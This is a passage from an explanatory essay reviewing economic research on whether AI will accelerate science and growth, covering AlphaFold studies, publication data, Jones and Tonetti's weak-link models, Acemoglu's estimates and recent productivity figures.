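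But Hassabis was describing the systems of early 2026, and the assumption runs to about 2036. Evidence in the chapter itself suggests it may not hold that long. Agrawal and colleagues cite the ARC puzzles, in which the solver has to infer a rule from two or three examples, as a model case of the reasoning that is hard for AI. In early 2024, leading AI models struggled to get more than 9 percent right. By January 2026, the best systems scored 54 percent on a harder version, close to the human baseline of 60 percent. Agrawal and colleagues still expected a gap to persist across the wide range of fields in which human judgment excels.

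The assumption is therefore more likely to hold for choosing questions and interpreting messy results than for work that software can check, such as mathematical proof. If the assumption fails, the formula will also need to change, because it counts only people as scientists. Even then, research would still need slow physical tests.

### What AlphaFold changed

The best evidence on how a gain at one stage of research spreads to others comes from AlphaFold2, the Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino-acid sequence. Determining one structure experimentally can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021, researchers gained free access to hundreds of thousands of predicted structures.

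Before AlphaFold's release, only 8 percent of the 570,000 proteins in a curated database had an experimental structure. AlphaFold added little for these proteins but supplied the first structure for the rest. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) compare how research on the two groups changed after the release. Basic research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to the others. By 2024 the gap was above 35 percent, according to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026).

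The number of experimental structures did not fall, even though AlphaFold seemed to do the same job at almost no cost. Many experimenters used its predictions as a starting point. By the end of the period, more than half of the newly solved structures with no close experimental match relied on AlphaFold templates. This fits the finding in *Superhuman Science* that better prediction need not reduce testing. Hill and Stein also suggest that tenured specialists may simply prefer to keep doing the experiments they were trained to do.

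Hill and Stein found no such rise in early drug research when they counted published experiments that test whether small molecules bind to the newly solved proteins. They suggest that biologists first have to work out which of these proteins matter in disease, which would make basic research the bottleneck. However, the estimates are noisy, and drug companies often keep such experiments private.

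The main result also compares two groups of proteins, so some of the 16 to 25 percent could be work that researchers would otherwise have done on proteins with known structures. The study is therefore stronger evidence that AI changed the direction of research than that it increased the total amount of research.

Agrawal and colleagues cite another AlphaFold study, by Cavalli, as evidence that AI raises the value of human judgment. They report that specialist laboratories responded to AlphaFold by hiring more biologists to check its predictions. But Hill and Stein say the study found that laboratories run by life scientists hired more computer scientists. If Hill and Stein are right, the study is better evidence of demand for AI skills than for biologists' judgment.

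### More papers on a narrower range of topics

The broadest study covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), later published in *Nature*, Hao, Xu and colleagues trained a language model to identify papers that used AI by their titles and abstracts. It found about 311,000, or 0.75 percent of the total.

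Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it led a project 1.37 years sooner. Teams on AI papers were 19 percent smaller, mostly because they had fewer junior members, as the 2026 formula would predict if AI improved designs or sped up testing.

These figures do not mean that AI triples a scientist's output. Scientists who take up AI may already have more money, better data or more ambition. Prolific scientists also have more chances to publish a paper that uses AI and so be counted as users. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared scientists at similar points early in their careers, and they conclude that AI itself contributes. But scientists with similar early records can still differ in other ways. A more recent study by Kusumegi and colleagues, which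 Agrawal and colleagues cite, links the use of language models to researchers posting 36 to 60 percent more preprints. More papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries, and Agrawal and colleagues worry that the extra submissions could overwhelm peer review, a stage that their formula leaves out.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and measured how widely batches of papers spread out. Batches of AI papers were 4.63 percent less spread out than batches of other papers, and the difference appeared in more than 70 percent of some 200 subfields. Engagement between papers that cite the same AI work was also 22 percent lower.

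The comparison shows that AI papers cluster more tightly than other papers. It doesn't establish that AI is shrinking the range of topics that science studies, which is how Hao and colleagues describe the result. AI papers make up under 1 percent of the total, so that range would shrink only if AI work displaced research on other topics.

The clustering most likely occurs because AI work gathers where data are plentiful. In *Using AI gives researchers a career boost* (Brown, 2026), James Evans, who co-wrote the study, said this need not continue if funders pay for data collection and for research that AI cannot yet help with. Oettl and his co-authors had anticipated the problem in *Superhuman Science*. A firm developing a drug tests the candidates most likely to work. Testing unlikely ones would produce data about unexplored regions, but much of the benefit would go to other researchers,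 so firms run too few of these tests.

Researchers disagree about whether this has happened with proteins. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, respond to the worry that AI narrows attention by presenting AlphaFold2 as evidence that it can redirect research. Mohnen and Gans find that experimenters solved more structures showing proteins in new shapes or attached to other molecules, but fewer from new protein families or with new folds. Future AI systems will learn from these experiments, so a narrower set could make them less reliable on unfamiliar proteins.

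## Oettl's place in the debate on whether AI will accelerate growth

Better laboratory tools may not add much to national growth, and economists disagree widely about how much they will. Agrawal and colleagues begin their 2026 chapter with two of these economists. Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated in 2024 that, over ten years, AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) by at most 0.55 percent and GDP by at most 0.90 percent. In the same year, Charles Jones considered what would follow if AI raised annual growth to perhaps 10 percent.

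Acemoglu estimates how many of workers' current tasks AI could do more cheaply within a decade. The gain in productivity is roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average saving. For example, if AI cut costs by 14 percent on tasks that make up 4 percent of the economy, productivity would rise by about 0.56 percent. He leaves out changes to science because large advances of that sort "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame". His upper limit therefore covers only the production of goods and services and excludes the route to growth that interests Oettl.

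Jones's 10 percent was a thought experiment, not a forecast. In his framework, long-run growth depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. If machines could do research, that number could grow much faster than the population. For the economy to grow by 10 percent a year, the combined supply of human and machine researchers would need to grow by 5 percent a year if φ is 0.5, as in the earlier examples, or by 30 percent if φ is −2, which fits American history better. Computing power for AI has grown by more than 30 percent a year, but this calculation assumes that machines can do everything a researcher does.

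### Why unlimited software would add so little

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026) have since modeled an economy in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. Every task is a potential weak link, because no amount of one can fully replace another. They set the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, at 0.3. Any value below 1 makes every task essential.

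The table shows the one-off gain in GDP that their formula gives in an extreme case, where AI makes some tasks infinitely productive and nothing else changes.

| Elasticity of substitution | All software (2% of GDP) | All cognitive labor (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

In their account of the past, growth came mostly from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost at least 87 percent of their TFP growth up to 2023. Automation also speeds up research, which improves the machines and lets them take over more tasks. Growth therefore accelerates in the model, but slowly, because output still depends on the tasks that people do.

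Agrawal and colleagues cite a result from the January version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). In that version, output is only 4 percent above its previous trend after 20 years and 19 percent above after 40. The figures are 3 and 13 percent in the March version, and 4 and 15 percent in Jones's May slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026).

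A second simulation assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10 percent by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The May slides show faster growth in this case. It rises to 13 percent by 2040 and keeps climbing, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blog's author expects at least 30 percent by then because he thinks automation will come sooner.

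The data behind both simulations are weak. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when firms automated them, a step they call "heroic". For American business as a whole, they estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

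### Bottlenecks inside research

Benjamin Jones, who has written with Charles Jones, applies similar reasoning to research itself. His 2025 paper, *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, divides research into many tasks. As Agrawal and colleagues describe it, progress per dollar depends on how many of the tasks machines can do, how much better than people they are at them, and how much of a bottleneck the remaining tasks are. With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula behind the table implies that research output would only double if AI became infinitely productive at tasks that make up half the cost of research.

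Agrawal and colleagues say that Benjamin Jones stresses automation, while they stress tools that help scientists. A more important difference for growth is that their formula simply multiplies the four stages of research and omits the bottlenecks in his model.

The same issue affects their reply to William Nordhaus of Yale. In 2015, Nordhaus examined whether progress in computing could bring an "economic singularity", after which growth would accelerate sharply. Computing is a small part of the economy, so rapid progress there spreads to the rest only if its products can replace those of other sectors. Nordhaus looked at how easily consumers and firms substitute one for the other and concluded that a singularity by this route was highly unlikely.

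In their 2019 chapter, Agrawal and colleagues suggested that a singularity, if it came, would probably come through a change in how people find knowledge in many fields outside information technology. This answers part of Nordhaus's objection, since a better battery or crop improves a slow sector directly. But research also has slow tasks, so the objection still applies in the form that Benjamin Jones gives it. Agrawal and colleagues also didn't claim that a singularity would come, and the model in the same chapter rules one out by assumption.

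### "Too early to tell"

Oettl and his co-authors write that either Acemoglu or Charles Jones could be correct and that it is "too early to tell" which. They agree with Jones that AI is already changing how people find knowledge, but like Acemoglu they expect bottlenecks to delay the gains and human judgment to remain important. They think Jones's work on weak links brings him closer to their own view.

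They also note that the people who build AI tend to share the more optimistic view Jones took in 2024. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that powerful AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. Agrawal and colleagues discount such forecasts because company heads may be too optimistic and bullish forecasts help them raise money.

They claim that even "relatively modest changes" to the knowledge production function could do more for long-run growth than AI's effect on the production of goods. Their example of a modest change in growth is a rise from 2 to 4 percent a year, which is modest only compared with an explosion in growth and which they would already regard as transformational. The table compares this rise with the other scenarios, using a trend of 2 percent for the two constant growth rates.

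| Scenario | Gain over trend after 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's upper limit for GDP | 0.9% | | |
| Jones and Tonetti, past patterns continue (March version) | | 3% | 13% |
| Growth of 4 percent | 21% | 47% | 117% |
| Growth of 10 percent | 113% | 353% | 1,950% |

Agrawal and colleagues do not say how likely growth of 4 percent is. In their formula, it would require scientific productivity to double with the same number of scientists. The United States has not sustained growth close to that rate. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of a recent essay by Charles Jones, reports that American income per person has grown about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Electrification, the internal combustion engine and the internet all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate.

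Jones's 10 percent comes from a paper about how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting in exchange for faster growth. Agrawal and colleagues explain this but use the paper only to frame the question of growth. They take no position on how large the risk is or whether developers should slow down. Their section on the downsides of AI covers strained peer review, the burden of knowledge and a model by Acemoglu and colleagues in which people rely on AI so heavily that they stop adding to shared knowledge. Jones argues for large spending on safety and thinks about $100 billion a year in the United States, a third of one percent of GDP, would be easy to justify.

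### Why the 2026 formula makes the gains permanent

A general rise in research productivity (ω in the 2026 chapter) speeds growth permanently in the 2026 model but only temporarily in the 2019 one. The hope that a modest improvement will have lasting effects therefore depends on which formula is used.

The difference comes from how much existing knowledge researchers can use. In the 2019 model, each researcher can reach only A^φ of the A existing ideas, with φ below 1. In the 2026 model, a team can draw on all of them, so φ is effectively 1. Agrawal and colleagues chose this form for simplicity and because it matches Romer's original function.

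The choice between the 2019 and 2026 models hardly matters for the first couple of decades. Suppose research productivity doubles in an economy growing at 2 percent, with the same 2019 parameters as before. After 20 years, the stock of ideas is about 1.4 times what it would otherwise have been in the 2019 model and about 1.5 times in the 2026 model. After a century, it is about 2.7 times as large in the 2019 model and 7 times in the 2026 model.

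The 2026 result also depends on an approximation that eventually fails. A team's chance of finding a good enough idea is 1 − e^(−βA), where A is the stock of ideas. Agrawal and colleagues replace this with βA, which is close to the exact chance when βA is small. If βA is 0.2, the exact chance is 18 percent, so the error is minor. But at 4 percent growth, the stock of ideas grows tenfold in less than 60 years. βA is then 2, which is impossible for a probability, while the exact chance is 86 percent and has little room left to rise. After that, a fixed number of teams would find roughly the same number of ideas each year while the stock kept growing, so the growth rate would fall toward zero.

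Another problem is that the formula fits history only if ω has fallen. If ω were constant, growth should have risen with the number of researchers, which increased greatly over the twentieth century, but growth did not rise. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated the rate of decline in 2020. In a passage quoted in Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*, they find that American research productivity halves every 13 years. If AI doubled ω once and the old decline continued, ω would be back where it started 13 years later.

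Agrawal and colleagues point out that this is a demanding measure. If the stock of ideas doubles while ω falls by a quarter, each scientist finds 50 percent more new ideas a year. In that sense, ideas can become easier to find even as ω falls. But steady growth requires the number of new ideas to grow as fast as the stock, and in this example it doesn't.

Whether a gain from AI would last therefore depends on why ω is falling. If each discovery makes the next one harder, faster discovery also makes ω fall faster, and the gain fades as in the 2019 model. If ω falls for reasons unrelated to the pace of discovery, such as more paperwork, a one-off improvement could raise growth permanently, as long as research effort kept growing to offset the decline. Most growth economists assume the first explanation, as do Jones and Tonetti, with φ at −2.

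### AI that speeds up AI research

Oettl's models take improvements in AI as given, and the abstract of the 2026 chapter calls them "exogenous improvements in AI". Agrawal and colleagues discuss AI research in words, but none of their equations includes an effect of better AI on the development of later AI. They note that researchers can test new code almost at once and run thousands of experiments a day. They also explain that an AI model's performance tends to rise as a power of the computing used to train it. If the exponent were 0.1, doubling performance would take 1,024 times as much computing.

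Jones and Tonetti's model shows how much such a loop could matter, although it treats all ideas as a single stock, without separating out AI research. Growth explodes if the model's measure of feedback strength is above 1. This measure is 2.06 in their fast simulation and 0.95 in the slow one. At 0.95, growth never explodes but eventually reaches 19 percent a year, long after the 40 years covered by the table. At 0.8, it would settle at 4 percent.

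Jones presents two scenarios in his May slides. One is business as usual. In the other, faster scenario, AI helps improve AI. Agents automate most coding, which leads to better algorithms and then to billions of virtual research assistants that run 100 times faster than people.

If the feedback is strong, the 2026 chapter understates how quickly AI could improve the design of drugs or materials. The feedback would not remove the slow stages that follow, such as clinical trials.

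### What the productivity figures show

U.S. productivity data show no explosion in growth so far. In the FRED series on private nonfarm businesses, TFP growth fell from 1.5 percent in 2024 to 0.8 percent in 2025. That fits poorly with Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation, in which income per person grows by more than 4 percent a year at the start and about 6 percent in 2030.

The effects in the slower scenarios are too small to tell apart in the figures. Acemoglu's estimate amounts to less than 0.1 percentage points a year, and Jones and Tonetti's slow case to less than 0.2 over its first 20 years. Swings like the one between 2024 and 2025 would hide effects of that size.

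TFP is also an imperfect measure of what Oettl and his co-authors are claiming. It can rise because workers and capital move to better-run firms, even if researchers find nothing new. A drug that AI helped to design this year may not reach patients for a decade. No one knows what growth would have been without AI, either. Jones suggests that earlier inventions such as electricity and semiconductors may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI may do the same. In that case, growth in income per person would stay near 2 percent even if AI had greatly improved research.
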